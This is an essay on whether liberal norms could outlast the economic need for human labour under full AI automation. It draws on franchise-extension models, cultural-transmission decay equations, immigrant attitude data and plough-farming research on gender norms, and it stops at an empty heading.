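# How long liberal norms might outlast the need for people's labour

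## The argument that liberal norms depend on the need for people's labour

Liberal norms are shared beliefs that people have a right to vote, speak freely, be treated equally by the law and be safe from arbitrary power. Whole populations have held these beliefs only recently. The first states appeared about five thousand years ago, and a few small ones, most famously in ancient Greece, let part of their people govern for a century or two. Otherwise kings, priests and warlords ruled almost everywhere until roughly two hundred years ago, when elected government began to spread. Many writers argue that it spread because industrial states and employers depended on ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave those people bargaining power. If they are right, artificial intelligence (AI) able to do nearly all such work would remove one of the supports of liberal norms. The norms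 might then fade within years, over generations or centuries, or not at all.

A *norm* here is a belief, common in a group, about how people ought to behave, which the group backs with approval or blame. An *institution* is a formal rule or body, such as a court, a constitution or a parliament. Economists often define institutions more broadly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, includes informal constraints. The narrower sense is more useful here because beliefs and formal rules can change separately. For example, a parliament can keep sitting after the public has stopped caring whether ministers obey it, and people may still believe in free speech under a government that jails them for speaking.

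Rulers and owners have a *labour incentive* to treat people well when they need those people's work, taxes or military service. People have *leverage* when they can harm the interests of rulers or owners, for example by striking, refusing to serve or revolting. The two often go together, but a mine owner may pay for a clinic even when no strike is likely, and peasants whom a landlord could easily replace may still burn down his house.

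*Full automation* means that machines do nearly all economically and militarily useful work better or more cheaply than people. The argument has this as a condition, and the world does not yet meet it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, put labour's share of American output at around 60 per cent and say it has been stable for over a century. The political scientist Carles Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, reports a modest fall, from about 64 per cent of national income in the postwar decades to 58 per cent from the mid-1980s. Software and robots did reduce some kinds of work. Almost 45 per cent of working-age Americans had routine jobs in the mid-1980s and 31 per cent in 2014, while managers and professionals grew from almost 28 per cent of employment in 1980 to 39 per cent in 2010. These figures predate current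 AI systems, so they provide a baseline but do not show how much work AI has displaced. Anton Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, an essay on life after full automation, doubts that full automation is close. For the foreseeable future, he expects AI to remain much better at some tasks than at others, and people to keep an advantage in the work that least suits machines.

### Why an elite might hand over the vote

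The best-known formal version of the argument comes from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they start by asking why a rich elite that controls the state would ever give the vote to the poor, who outnumber the rich and will tend to tax them once they can vote.

Their answer is that the elite feared revolution and could not prevent it with promises. In the model, a revolution always succeeds but destroys part of the country's capital. In most years the poor are too disorganised to attempt one. Occasionally a war or a slump makes an attempt possible, and the elite must choose between paying the poor off and sharing power. The poor know that the elite will have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes.

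A poor household has a yearly income of *y* without transfers, and *T* is the largest net transfer it can receive before taxes drive the rich to move their capital out of reach. Each year has a probability *q* of bringing a credible threat of revolution, and *β* is the weight that people put on next year relative to this one. Democracy gives the household *y* + *T* every year. The best offer from an elite still in power is worth, as a yearly average, *y* + *T* × [1 − *β*(1 − *q*)], because the transfers stop in every year without a threat. If a revolution would give the household more than this but less than *y* + *T*, only the vote prevents one.

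Suppose that *y* is 50, *T* is 20, *β* is 0.9 and a revolution is worth 61 a year. Democracy is then worth 70. The elite's best offer is worth 52 + 18*q*, which is less than 61 if threats come in fewer than half of all years. So people who can threaten revolution only occasionally get the vote. Those who can threaten it constantly get welfare without the vote, because the elite has to keep its word to them. Acemoglu and Robinson see this pattern in nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time and got a welfare state before democracy.

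Their British evidence fits this account well. Earl Grey, introducing the reform bill of 1831, told parliament that his principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The reform of 1867 followed a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, and it raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. They concede that the American evidence is more mixed.

This first model doesn't help explain how long democracy lasts, because it includes the assumption that nobody can withdraw the vote once the elite has granted it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2005) drop that assumption in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* and let the elite mount a coup. The elite now compares what a coup would destroy with what democracy costs it in taxes, and both amounts depend on what the elite owns.

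An elite of industrialists and professionals should tolerate democracy more readily than an elite of landlords, because it has less to fear from voters and more to fear from disorder. Land cannot move abroad, so a government can tax it heavily or divide it up, but a coup does it little damage. A factory owner can invest elsewhere if taxes rise, which discourages voters from raising them. The factory also depends on suppliers delivering on time and workers turning up and making an effort, and political violence disrupts both. Skills are even harder to seize than factories, because they produce nothing unless their owner chooses to work. As evidence, Acemoglu and Robinson point to the coups that met demands for land reform in Guatemala in 1954 and Brazil in 1964. They also contrast Costa Rica, where smallholders grew the coffee and democracy has lasted since 1948, with Guatemala and El Salvador,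 where coffee was grown on large estates and the elites chose repression. But they call the link from economic development to democracy "only a conjecture lacking empirical support", and older economic institutions may have caused both.

Schooling gave owners something to gain, in addition to the things they feared. In Boix's account of the postwar decades, business profited from a healthy and well-trained workforce, so part of what voters demanded was also good for owners. Moritz von Knebel (2026) accepts this point in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracy arose and what automation may do to it, but adds that schools take decades to pay off and their gains spread over the whole economy, so a single factory owner had little reason to want schools.

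Once democracy exists, Acemoglu and Robinson expect it to last for some time even after the original threat has passed. People build parties and trade unions around it and will fight to keep them, and the majority may gain influence over the army. These are all forms of leverage. Their account gives ideas less weight than any other, and belief in democracy plays almost no part in it. But in the earlier paper they attribute votes for women in Britain, one of the largest extensions of the franchise, mostly to a change in social values, since the suffragettes posed no serious threat of revolution and women's votes did not shift much money from rich to poor.

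### Values and sources of energy

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris makes a broader claim about values themselves. He finds three successive systems of values over the last twenty thousand years, each tied to a way of obtaining energy. Foragers prize equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers prize hierarchy and tolerate less violence. People in societies that burn fossil fuels prize most kinds of equality and tolerate very little violence. Morris attributes these changes to competition between groups. Large-scale farming needs many workers and a complex division of labour, so communities that accepted rank and obedience outlasted those that did not. If the way of obtaining energy changes again, he expects people to abandon today's values too, "at some point fairly soon".

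Morris's theory explains which values a society ends up with, but it explains much less about how long they take to change. His opening story suggests that the delay can be long. In a Greek village in 1982, he saw an old man riding a donkey while his wife walked beside it under a heavy sack. Asked why she was not riding, the man answered that she had no donkey. Morris classes the man's values as those of a farming society, yet the archaeologists he was with had reached the village by Land Rover and bus, and Greece already ran on fossil fuels. One anecdote is weak evidence, but if Morris has classified the man's values correctly, they had outlived their economic basis.

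Critics have argued that the scheme is too coarse. Connor Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, a review of the book, endorses the classicist Richard Seaford's objection that Athens was a farming society with democratic values, and that it is too important to treat as a minor exception. Pitetti adds that poor farming regions today belong to the same fossil-fuel economy as rich industrial ones, so one source of energy supports very different values in different places. Both objections leave room for a looser version in which the economy makes some values easier to sustain than others, but that version doesn't predict how long liberal norms would last once people's labour was no longer needed.

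### What full automation would take away

Full automation would remove the conditions on which Acemoglu and Robinson's account depends. Strikes would not hurt owners whose machines do the work, and refusals to serve would not weaken a state whose machines do the fighting. If machines could also watch crowds and break them up, revolution would no longer be a serious prospect, and its value to a poor household in the formulas above would fall below *y*. The elite would then not need to offer anything. Schooling future workers would no longer pay for itself. Elections, meanwhile, would become more dangerous to owners, because most people would live on transfers, the gap between them and the owners would be wide and hard to justify by merit, and voters could seize a share of the machines without disrupting anyone's work.

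The last step is the least secure. Boix uses much the same framework but reaches a milder forecast for rich democracies. As incomes grow, an extra dollar matters less to the wealthy, so they may tolerate higher taxes. Owners who can move their assets abroad have less to fear from voters, and politicians who want to win elections have to respond to people who are losing out. Boix is gloomier about poorer countries with weak democratic institutions. His optimism also fits partial automation better than full automation, in which, as he says, the split is simply between capital and labour.

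The need for people's labour can equally be a reason to deny them freedom. Landlords before industrialisation badly needed their peasants, and slave owners needed their slaves, but neither need produced a right to vote. The difference in the industrial case seems to have been the combination of a need for skill and effort, which are hard to extract by force, and workers who could organise. So automation threatens a narrower support for liberal norms than "usefulness", and one that has existed for a much shorter time.

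Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from elites and votes to economies, states and cultures. They argue that these systems serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. A government needs taxes from productive citizens. It recruits its police and soldiers from the population, and they may refuse orders, so it cannot antagonise people too much. It also governs through officials and judges who use their own discretion. AI could replace people in each of these roles without anyone planning to disempower them, because firms and states that keep relying on people would fall behind those that do not.

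In the milder of the futures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, elections continue and living standards may even rise, but votes affect less and less of what happens. Democratic institutions would then remain after citizens had lost the influence those institutions were built to give them. Public payments to people without work are the obvious remedy, but they would leave citizens relying for income on a state that no longer depends on them for revenue.

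In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power. In their view, AI that replaces labour removes the first incentive and weakens the second. They compare this to oil states that live on oil revenue and neglect their people, though they allow for exceptions such as Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil.

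*The Intelligence Curse* grants that culture and institutions have great inertia, but predicts that incentives will win in the long run because states compete. It cites the change from bronze to iron, drawing on work by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce and armed a small class of charioteers, who dominated. Iron could arm much of the population, and power spread out again. On this view, a ruler's convictions matter little in the end, because a state that spends heavily on people it does not need will lose ground to one that spends the money on machines.

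The argument depends on how much ground a country would lose to rivals by continuing to support people whose labour it no longer needs. If full automation makes an economy many times richer, keeping everyone housed, fed and enfranchised might take a very small share of output, and a rival that saved this share would gain only a slight edge. Drago and Laine reply that neither competition nor greed has a natural stopping point. That may be true, but a slight edge takes a long time to become decisive, and the question here is how long liberal norms might last.

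### Other explanations of democracy

This argument holds only if the need for people's labour was a major reason liberal norms spread. If something else spread them, removing the labour incentive might do them little harm.

The oldest explanation for the rise of liberal norms is that Enlightenment ideas made it hard for educated people to see a society that excluded most of its members as just. Acemoglu and Robinson object that the timing is wrong. Educated people across Europe could read Rousseau and Paine by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden democratised long after Britain and France had begun, and reform tended to come amid unrest. This suggests that ideas were not sufficient on their own, but they may still have shaped what the crowds demanded or made soldiers reluctant to fire on them. If ideas were the main cause, automation would threaten liberal norms only by changing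 people's beliefs.

Religion is another possible source of liberal norms. The sociologist Robert Woodberry credits them to Protestant missionaries, who brought mass schooling, printing and voluntary associations to many colonies. Norms with that origin would depend on churches, schools and habits of association, some of which could survive the end of paid work.

Democracy may also have spread by example. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* recounts how the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany preceded reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Neighbouring rulers may have admired the new institutions or feared similar uprisings, and the episode fits both explanations equally well. If countries became democratic partly because their neighbours were, the loss of a few leading democracies could weaken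 democracy in countries whose own economies had changed little, and the decline would come in waves.

Among the rival explanations, war between states is the closest to the labour argument. Von Knebel notes that European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed mass armies and the taxes to pay for them. He finds this more convincing than fear of revolt, but his evidence against fear of revolt is thin. It rests largely on the weak correlation across countries between private gun ownership and democracy, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson mean the threat of strikes, riots and crowds in the capital, which don't require guns. If war was the main cause, the key date is when armies are automated, and much of the original support for liberal norms may already have gone.

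von Knebel separates the causes that brought democracy about from those that have kept it going, and the second group may matter more here. Democracies have tended to grow faster, to choose their wars more carefully and to learn more about their own mistakes. A system can outlive its first cause if it has acquired another. Von Knebel's worry is that AI would erode the newer advantages as well, by giving autocrats better information and cheaper repression.

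### How fast the norms would go

The historical record alone is a weak basis for a forecast. Democracy has been widespread for two centuries of the five thousand years in which states have existed, or 4 per cent of the time, which gives some reason to doubt that it is permanent. But this figure measures how rare democracy has been, not how long a norm lasts once it is widely held. Other widespread beliefs and practices have varied in how long they lasted. European witch-hunting rose and collapsed within about two centuries, while Christianity and Islam spread far and have lasted for well over a thousand years.

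Leicht sets out three views of what would follow full automation, and each implies a different speed. On the "thin veneer" view, democratic institutions, welfare and charity rest on leverage. The powerful conceded rights to groups able to take them, and would stop honouring those rights once the groups had nothing left to withhold. Liberal norms would then decline within years, or perhaps a few election cycles, of people losing their leverage. This view follows most naturally from a model in which only incentives matter.

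The "deep utopia" view predicts that liberal norms will not decay. Its defenders, among them the AI company Mechanize, hold that people care about one another's welfare and will share freely once there is enough to share. They point out that societies have given a growing share of their income to welfare and charity for centuries. Leicht finds no convincing structural reason for the trend to continue, but he grants that it continued even as armies became smaller and more technical, when a strict theory of leverage would have predicted a break. He is more doubtful of the claim that abundance makes generosity cheap. A medieval peasant's life would cost very little today, but nobody can buy it, because the goods on sale and the prices of services have changed along with incomes.

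Leicht holds the "thick veneer" view, that institutions would keep running for quite some time through inertia and values people had acquired before automation. Beyond that, he argues, redistribution depends on the experience of facing similar risks in the same labour market, which lets taxpayers imagine being out of work themselves. Owners who had never shared that experience would gradually come to see everyone else as freeloaders. Cuts would follow, and people without leverage could not reverse them. Leicht gives no number of years, but if the norm rests on having worked, or on having grown up among people who worked, it should weaken as the generations with that experience die.

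His main evidence is the American cut to foreign aid, which he takes to show that even small and effective spending is vulnerable when its recipients have no leverage. This is an imperfect test, because the recipients were never voters or fellow citizens of the people who paid. The cut shows how charity towards outsiders can end, but not how long people go on honouring the claims of those they regard as members of their own society.

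The thick veneer and the deep utopia would also look alike at first. In both, courts sit, pensions arrive and most people still say that everyone should have a vote. Leicht concludes that by the time decay became visible, it might be too late to repair. To decide between the two views in advance, we need evidence from places where a norm lost its economic or military reason long enough ago that there is a record of what happened to it afterwards.

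## How norms are passed on and how their decay can be calculated

A norm that has lost its original reason can survive only if people keep teaching it. How long it lasts depends on how much of it each generation adopts from the one before. Researchers have measured this share for many attitudes, but seldom for liberal norms.

### Parents, peers and public institutions

Most children get their first norms from their parents. The economists Bisin and Verdier (2020), in *Cultural Transmission*, call this vertical transmission. They call it oblique transmission when children imitate older people outside the family, such as teachers, and horizontal transmission when they imitate people their own age.

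Norms change more slowly when parents pass them to children (vertical transmission) than when they spread among peers (horizontal transmission). *Culture* (Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli, 2019), a study of immigrants' descendants in the United States, compares vertical transmission to genetic inheritance, which is slow to change, and horizontal transmission to an epidemic, which can carry a new belief through a population in a few generations.

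Schools, laws and the media mostly work from outside the family, and a government can change them for everyone at once. A new curriculum reaches every pupil within a few years. A ban on beating children changes what children see adults do, even if their parents dislike it. Newspapers and television also reach adults long after their parents have stopped teaching them, and AI systems that people talk to every day could do the same. So a government that no longer needed people's labour could stop schools from teaching liberal norms rather than wait for those norms to fade.

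### Why people copy norms

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, treat norms as rules of thumb. Working out what is best in every situation takes time and leads to harmful mistakes, and copying earlier generations is a quicker and safer way to get a fairly good answer. Giuliano and Nunn (2021) give the example of maize in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*. Cooks in many parts of Latin America traditionally boil it with limestone or ash. This prevents pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin, but the people who first followed the custom did not know that.

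People who copy a norm without knowing its reason will not notice when the reason disappears. If the labour argument is right, universal suffrage was partly a concession to people who could strike or revolt. Few voters today think of it that way, so the end of strikes would give them no obvious reason to stop supporting it.

Parents may also work hard at passing on their values. In a model that Bisin and Verdier published in 2001, parents want their children to share their values and put effort into teaching them. A child whose parents fail copies someone at random from the rest of society. Suppose that a share *p* of adults hold norm A and the rest hold norm B, and that the two groups' teaching succeeds with probabilities *d*(A) and *d*(B). The share holding A in the next generation is then

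*p* + *p*(1 − *p*)[*d*(A) − *d*(B)]

The share of adults who hold norm A changes only if one group teaches more successfully than the other. If a fifth of adults hold A and succeed 60 per cent of the time, while the majority succeeds 20 per cent of the time, A's share rises from 20 to 26.4 per cent.

Minority parents have a reason to try harder to teach their norm, because a child who copies at random will probably pick up the majority's. For the same reason, majority parents can leave the teaching to society. Bisin and Verdier's main result is that when family and society substitute for each other in this way, both norms can survive indefinitely. A decline in liberal norms might therefore stop well before they disappeared, as the remaining believers taught them more deliberately. The early decline could still be quick, since parents today may put little effort into teaching norms that nearly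 everyone around them holds.

### The decay equation

A simpler calculation leaves out parents' effort and assumes that the same fraction of a norm survives each generation. Let *x*(*t*) be the percentage of people in generation *t* who hold the norm, and let *x*\* be the level that the new incentives favour. The transmission rate *r* is the fraction of the gap between them that is still there one generation later:

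*x*(*t*+1) = *x*\* + *r*(*x*(*t*) − *x*\*)

This happens if a fraction *r* of each generation copies random members of the previous one and everyone else responds to current incentives. If everyone copied, the old distribution of norms would persist for ever.

After *t* generations, the gap is *r* to the power *t* times its original size. The half-life is the value of *t* at which this equals one half, so

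half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(*r*) generations

With generations of 25 years, the results are as follows.

| Transmission rate *r* | Half-life | Gap left after 4 generations (100 years) | Gap left after 8 generations (200 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 years | 6% | 0.4% |
| 0.7 | 49 years | 24% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 78 years | 41% | 17% |
| 0.9 | about 165 years | 66% | 43% |

Suppose that 90 per cent of people believe in votes for all and that the new incentives favour a level of 30 per cent. Support falls below half after about 40 years if *r* is 0.5, and after about 260 years if *r* is 0.9.

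Long half-lives are hard to estimate because they are very sensitive to *r*. An estimate of 0.9 ± 0.05 is quite precise by the standards of social science, yet the half-life could still be anywhere from 107 to 338 years.

Nobody knows *x*\* for liberal norms under full automation, and it matters as much as *r*. If it were 80 per cent, even rapid decay would leave a large majority in favour of votes for all. The value could also differ between groups, because full automation would weaken owners' reasons to respect other people's votes, while everyone would still have as much reason to want their own. Average support across the population could then stay high while the norm disappeared among the people who controlled the machines.

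### Why a norm may hold and then collapse

The curve is smooth only if *r* and *x*\* stay constant, and they may change if laws and norms support each other. Courts that protect free speech make it seem normal, and people who think it normal object when a minister ignores the courts. *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023) lists feedback between culture and institutions as one of three areas in which the field has recently made great progress.

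Feedback can make a norm's decline speed up after it has slowed. Suppose that support for a norm starts at 90 per cent, *r* is 0.8, and the new incentives favour a level of 45 per cent for as long as a law protects the norm. Parliament repeals the law once support falls below half, and the favoured level then drops to 10 per cent. Support takes ten generations to fall below half, by which time it is losing only about one percentage point per generation. It loses eight points in the generation after repeal. Someone who had measured the decline just before repeal would have expected it to level off.

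The economist Timur Kuran, who wrote about the sudden fall of communist governments in 1989, gave another reason for abrupt change. People hide opinions that would get them into trouble, so a custom or regime can look secure when many of its apparent supporters want it gone. Each person will speak out once enough others have, but how many is enough differs from person to person. In a group of a hundred, one person might defy a custom alone, another once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, until all hundred defy it. If the second person waits for two others instead of one, nobody follows the first, although only one person in the group is different. Liberal norms could be vulnerable in the same way, because an owner who privately thinks that people living on transfers should not vote has good reason to keep quiet while everyone else seems to disagree.

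Peyton Young, also an economist, studied conventions that people follow because others do, such as which side of the road to drive on. Suppose two people who follow the old convention each gain 2 from dealing with each other, two who follow a new one each gain 3, and a mismatched pair gains nothing. A person who meets others at random should switch only once more than 40 per cent of them have switched. The old convention can therefore last a very long time even though everyone would prefer the new one. In Young's models, chance deviations eventually carry the population past the threshold, and then it changes quickly. Obedience to the courts may work like this among officials and army officers, because an officer who refuses an illegal order takes a much smaller risk if the others are refusing too.

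### Measured rates among the descendants of immigrants

To estimate *r*, researchers need people whose surroundings changed and whose families' earlier norms can be reconstruced. Immigrants come close to this, and some researchers have used the children of immigrants from plough-using peoples in the same way. Giavazzi and colleagues compared people of British, German, Irish, Italian, Mexican, Polish and Scandinavian descent on 24 attitudes, using data from 1978 to 2014 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll.

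The survey does not follow families over time, so they built an artificial dynasty for each origin. It starts with immigrants born between 1892 and 1916 and continues in 25-year steps to a fourth generation born from 1967 onwards. Because the earliest immigrants were so few, they added immigrants born between 1917 and 1941 to the first generation. They then estimated how far each generation was from the American norm, after allowing for income, education, religion and other differences. They defined the norm as the average among people of European descent whose families had been in the country for at least four generations.

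An attitude counted as converging in a group if the gap had at least halved. If the gap at least halves between immigrants and their children, *r* is at most 0.5. If it at least halves by the fourth generation, three steps after the immigrants, *r* averages at most 0.79 and the half-life is at most 75 years. The table gives the percentage of cases that met each test, averaged over the attitudes in each category and the seven groups.

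| Attitudes towards | Gap halved by second generation | Gap halved by fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (whether others are trustworthy, fair and helpful) | 33% | 81% |
| Family | 43% | 67% |
| Women's roles | 43% | 64% |
| Religion | 46% | 60% |
| Abortion | 50% | 57% |
| Whether work or luck brings success | 57% | 57% |
| Sexual behaviour | 43% | 43% |
| Government and politics | 43% | 38% |

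Trust is a good example of why two generations are too few to calculate a half-life. Giavazzi and colleagues estimated how strongly trust in the old country, among people in the founding immigrants' age group, predicts trust in each generation in America. The coefficient is 0.52 for the immigrants, 0.49 for their children, 0.32 for their grandchildren and 0.31 for the fourth generation. The first two figures imply a half-life of about 290 years, while the first and last imply about 100. For frequency of prayer, the coefficient falls from 0.41 to 0.21 in one generation and to 0.04 in the next, so its half-life is about 25 years or less.

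Yet by the fourth generation, prayer had moved halfway to the American norm in only four of the seven groups. Descendants can lose their ancestors' habits without adopting their neighbours'. Similarly, a half-life for liberal norms would measure how fast they fade, but we couldn't use it to predict what people would believe instead.

Giavazzi and colleagues explain the different speeds with a model in which children choose whether to assimilate. A child gains by sharing the attitudes of the people they deal with, but loses something by abandoning what their parents taught. Trusting strangers is useful in business and everyday life, so attitudes to cooperation should converge. Views on abortion or the role of government matter less in such dealings, and parents may care more about them. In this model, unlike Bisin and Verdier's, parents in a small minority make less effort to pass on their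 attitudes, because their children will mostly deal with the majority. A minority assimilates completely if it is below a certain size, and otherwise not at all.

None of the 24 attitudes concerned free speech or the right to vote. The closest were attitudes on whether women are suited to politics, whether the government should reduce income differences, and whether it should help the poor. The first two each converged in four of the seven groups, and the third in only two. This suggests that half-lives of more than 75 years are common for political norms. But the estimates are rough, because the first generation included only 19 Irish and 22 Scandinavian immigrants who had answered the question about trust, and people with mixed ancestry chose which country to name.

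Immigrants also differ from the citizens of a society that has lost its labour incentive, because they live among a majority with other norms, and under that majority's laws and schools. The citizens of an automated country would at first be surrounded by people who shared their liberal norms, so their norms should fade more slowly than immigrants' attitudes, unless the government or media owners try to change those norms.

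### Stable climates and lasting traditions

Some groups give up their norms much faster than others. Giuliano and Nunn give the example of the Puritans who settled on Providence Island, off Nicaragua, in the early seventeenth century and abandoned their traditional values for large-scale slavery and privateering. To explain such differences, they build on Boyd and Richerson's idea that children benefit from copying their parents only if both generations live in similar environments.

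In their model, some people copy the previous generation and others pay a cost *c* to find out what works best now. The right action brings a gain *b* and the wrong one an equal loss. In each generation there is a probability *s* of a shock that may change which action is right. Copying becomes less reliable as more people do it, because fewer are checking whether the old answer still works. The share of people who copy therefore settles at the point where copying and checking pay equally well:

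*r* = (*c* − *sb*) / [*c*(1 − *s*)]

If *s*, the chance of a shock, is above *c*/*b*, nobody copies. After a lasting change in conditions, the share of people who copy acts as the transmission rate, *r*, in the decay equation. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 5, a 5 per cent chance of a shock gives an *r* of 0.95 and a half-life of about 320 years. A 20 per cent chance gives 0.75 and 60 years, and a 40 per cent chance gives 0.33 and 16 years.

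Giuliano and Nunn tested the idea with reconstructed temperatures for the years 500 to 1900, which they divided into seventy 20-year generations. They measured how much the average temperature of each people's homeland had varied between generations, and compared this with how much their descendants value tradition today. Across 74 countries, instability one standard deviation higher was associated with a score 0.20 points lower on a six-point scale, or 36 per cent of a standard deviation. Among people living in the same country the association was far smaller, about 5 per cent of a standard deviation, so other differences between countries may account for much of the cross-country result.

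They also found that behaviour persisted less where the ancestral climate was less stable. The share of women in the labour force in 1970 predicted the share in 2012 with a coefficient of 0.66 in the country with the most stable ancestral climate, and of about zero in the country with the least stable. In the United States, one standard deviation more ancestral instability made the daughters of immigrants 4.4 percentage points less likely to have a husband of the same origin, compared with an average of 32 per cent. It also made people of foreign ancestry 3.1 points less likely to speak a foreign language at home, compared with an average of 12 per cent.

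Other economists dispute the results for individuals. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, a replication with the same main title, found mismatches between the article and its computer code. After they corrected these, the effects shrank and almost always lost statistical significance. Giuliano and Nunn (2024), in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, reply that their tables are correct and that the critics mostly prefer different samples, for example without rural residents. They accept that leaving out rural residents greatly weakens some of their results on Native American languages, though this also removes 65 per cent of the people in the main sample. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, the journal version of the replication, say that several inconsistencies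 remain after a published correction. The replication does not cover the comparisons between countries, but those are the most open to other explanations. For now, the reasoning behind the model is more convincing than the sizes of the measured effects.

If that reasoning is right, rapid automation would shorten the half-life of every inherited norm, including liberal ones. People whose parents' skills and careers had become useless would have less reason to rely on their parents' views about other things. Easier access to information would have a similar effect, because it makes checking easier, which lowers *c*. In the example with a 20 per cent chance of a shock, cutting *c* from 5 to 3 reduces the half-life from 60 years to 20.

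The effect would not be immediate, because parents in the model pass their readiness to copy on to their children. But industrial countries have already had two centuries of fast economic change, so their people may copy less than their ancestors did. Giuliano and Nunn find that people in richer countries value tradition less, but also point out that weaker attachment to tradition may have helped those countries grow rich. If growth did weaken tradition, half-lives from the distant past are probably too long for liberal norms today.

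## Plough farming and beliefs about women's work

Some economists trace the belief that a woman's place is in the home to the use of the plough. Few people in rich countries now plough for a living, so if these economists are right, a norm can last for several generations after the economic reason for it has gone.

### Boserup's hypothesis

The Danish economist Ester Boserup proposed the idea in 1970, after comparing shifting cultivation with plough farming. In shifting cultivation, people work small plots with hoes and digging sticks, and women do much of the labour. Ploughing takes grip and upper-body strength, to pull the plough or control the animal that pulls it, which gave men an advantage. Ploughed land also needs less weeding, which was usually a job for women and children. Small children are also easier to look after while hoeing, which a woman can stop at any moment, than while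 working with a team of oxen, which are dangerous for children to be around.

So men took over the fields and women worked at home. In Boserup's account, people came to see this arrangement as natural and kept believing this after they left farming. The belief would then be one of the rules of thumb that people copy without knowing the reason. A society that expects women to stay at home may also limit their right to own property, or specialise in heavy industries that employ few women, and either would make the belief harder to abandon.

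### Matching old customs to living people

In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested the hypothesis with the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database compiled by the anthropologist George Peter Murdock that describes the customs of 1,265 peoples before they industrialised. It records whether 1,156 of these peoples used the plough, and 159 did.

They first checked whether women had done less farm work where people ploughed. On a scale from 1 (only men farm) to 5 (only women farm), the average society scores 3, and societies with the plough score 0.88 lower than otherwise similar ones without it. In a smaller sample of 186 societies with figures for separate tasks, women in ploughing societies did less of every farm task, above all planting, tending crops and preparing the soil. They did not clearly make up for this with other work, such as trading or caring for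 animals.

The next step was to link these customs to people alive today. An *ancestral practice* is a custom that observers recorded for a people before industrialisation and that researchers assign to its descendants. Alesina and colleagues matched 7,612 modern languages by hand to Murdock's peoples. They then combined a map of languages with a map of population, in squares about a kilometre wide, and calculated a score for each country or district:

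*P* = sum over all peoples *e* of (*N*(*e*) / *N*) × *I*(*e*)

Here *N* is the total population, *N*(*e*) is the number of residents linked to people *e*, and *I*(*e*) is 1 if that people used the plough and 0 otherwise. A country of ten million scores 0.6 if six million of its residents speak the languages of plough-using peoples.

Language is an imperfect guide to descent, because whole populations have sometimes changed their language. The records are also more recent than the word "ancestral" suggests, since observers described 876 of the 1,265 peoples between 1900 and 1950. The *Atlas* seldom records when a people took up the plough. The historian Fernand Braudel dated its adoption in Mesopotamia to the fourth millennium BC, but for most peoples the date is unknown. We therefore cannot calculate a half-life from these data, even if the link between ploughing and modern beliefs is real.

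### How large the differences are

Alesina and colleagues compared countries with similar incomes, climates, farmland and early political organisation. The table gives the difference between a country where everyone descends from plough users and one where nobody does. The last column gives the difference for one standard deviation of ancestral plough use, a more typical contrast between two countries.

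| Outcome | Average country | Full ancestral plough use | One standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 15 to 64 in the labour force, 2000 | 51% | 12.4 points lower | 5.85 points lower |
| Firms with a woman among the main owners, 2000s | 35% | 15.2 points lower | 7.2 points lower |
| Seats in national parliaments held by women, 2000 | 12% | 4.8 points lower | 2.3 points lower |

The result for women in parliament depends on adjusting for income. Countries whose people descend from plough farmers tend to be richer, and richer countries elect more women, so without the adjustment the gap is about half as large and could easily be due to chance. The other two gaps barely change without it. Still, ancestral plough use accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation between countries in women's participation in the labour force.

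Europeans have ploughed for thousands of years, yet many now think of themselves as leaders in equality between the sexes, which seems to contradict the hypothesis. Alesina and colleagues reply that Western countries are above average in equality but not at the top. In 2000 the United States ranked 47th of 181 countries for women's participation in the labour force and 50th of 156 for women's share of political seats. But the hypothesis cannot explain why some European countries are more equal than others, because nearly all Europeans descend from plough users.

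Countries differ in too many ways to control for all of them, so comparisons within a country are more convincing. In census data on 4.5 million women in eight countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, women from plough-using peoples were on average 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than other women in the same district. That is about a third of the gap between countries. The estimated gaps in Nepal, Malaysia, Uganda, Chile, Cambodia and Bolivia range from 3.5 to 10 points. There was no clear gap in Mongolia or the Philippines. In Mongolia, even the peoples with ploughs lived mainly from their herds, but Alesina and colleagues have no explanation for the Philippine result.

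These samples are less informative than their size suggests. The Bolivian data cover 174,000 women but only six ethnic groups, which differ in many ways besides how they farm. A few groups with unusual histories could therefore produce the result.

The survey evidence is mixed. Alesina and colleagues used World Values Survey answers from many countries on whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. On average, 47 per cent of people agreed. Within a country, agreement was about 10 percentage points higher in districts where everyone's ancestors used the plough than in districts where no one's did, though this estimate is imprecise. In the same survey, ancestral plough use made no difference to whether women worked. The survey does not record ethnicity, so Alesina and colleagues inferred people's ancestry from where they lived, and they think this may have hidden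 a real difference.

### Did the plough cause the belief?

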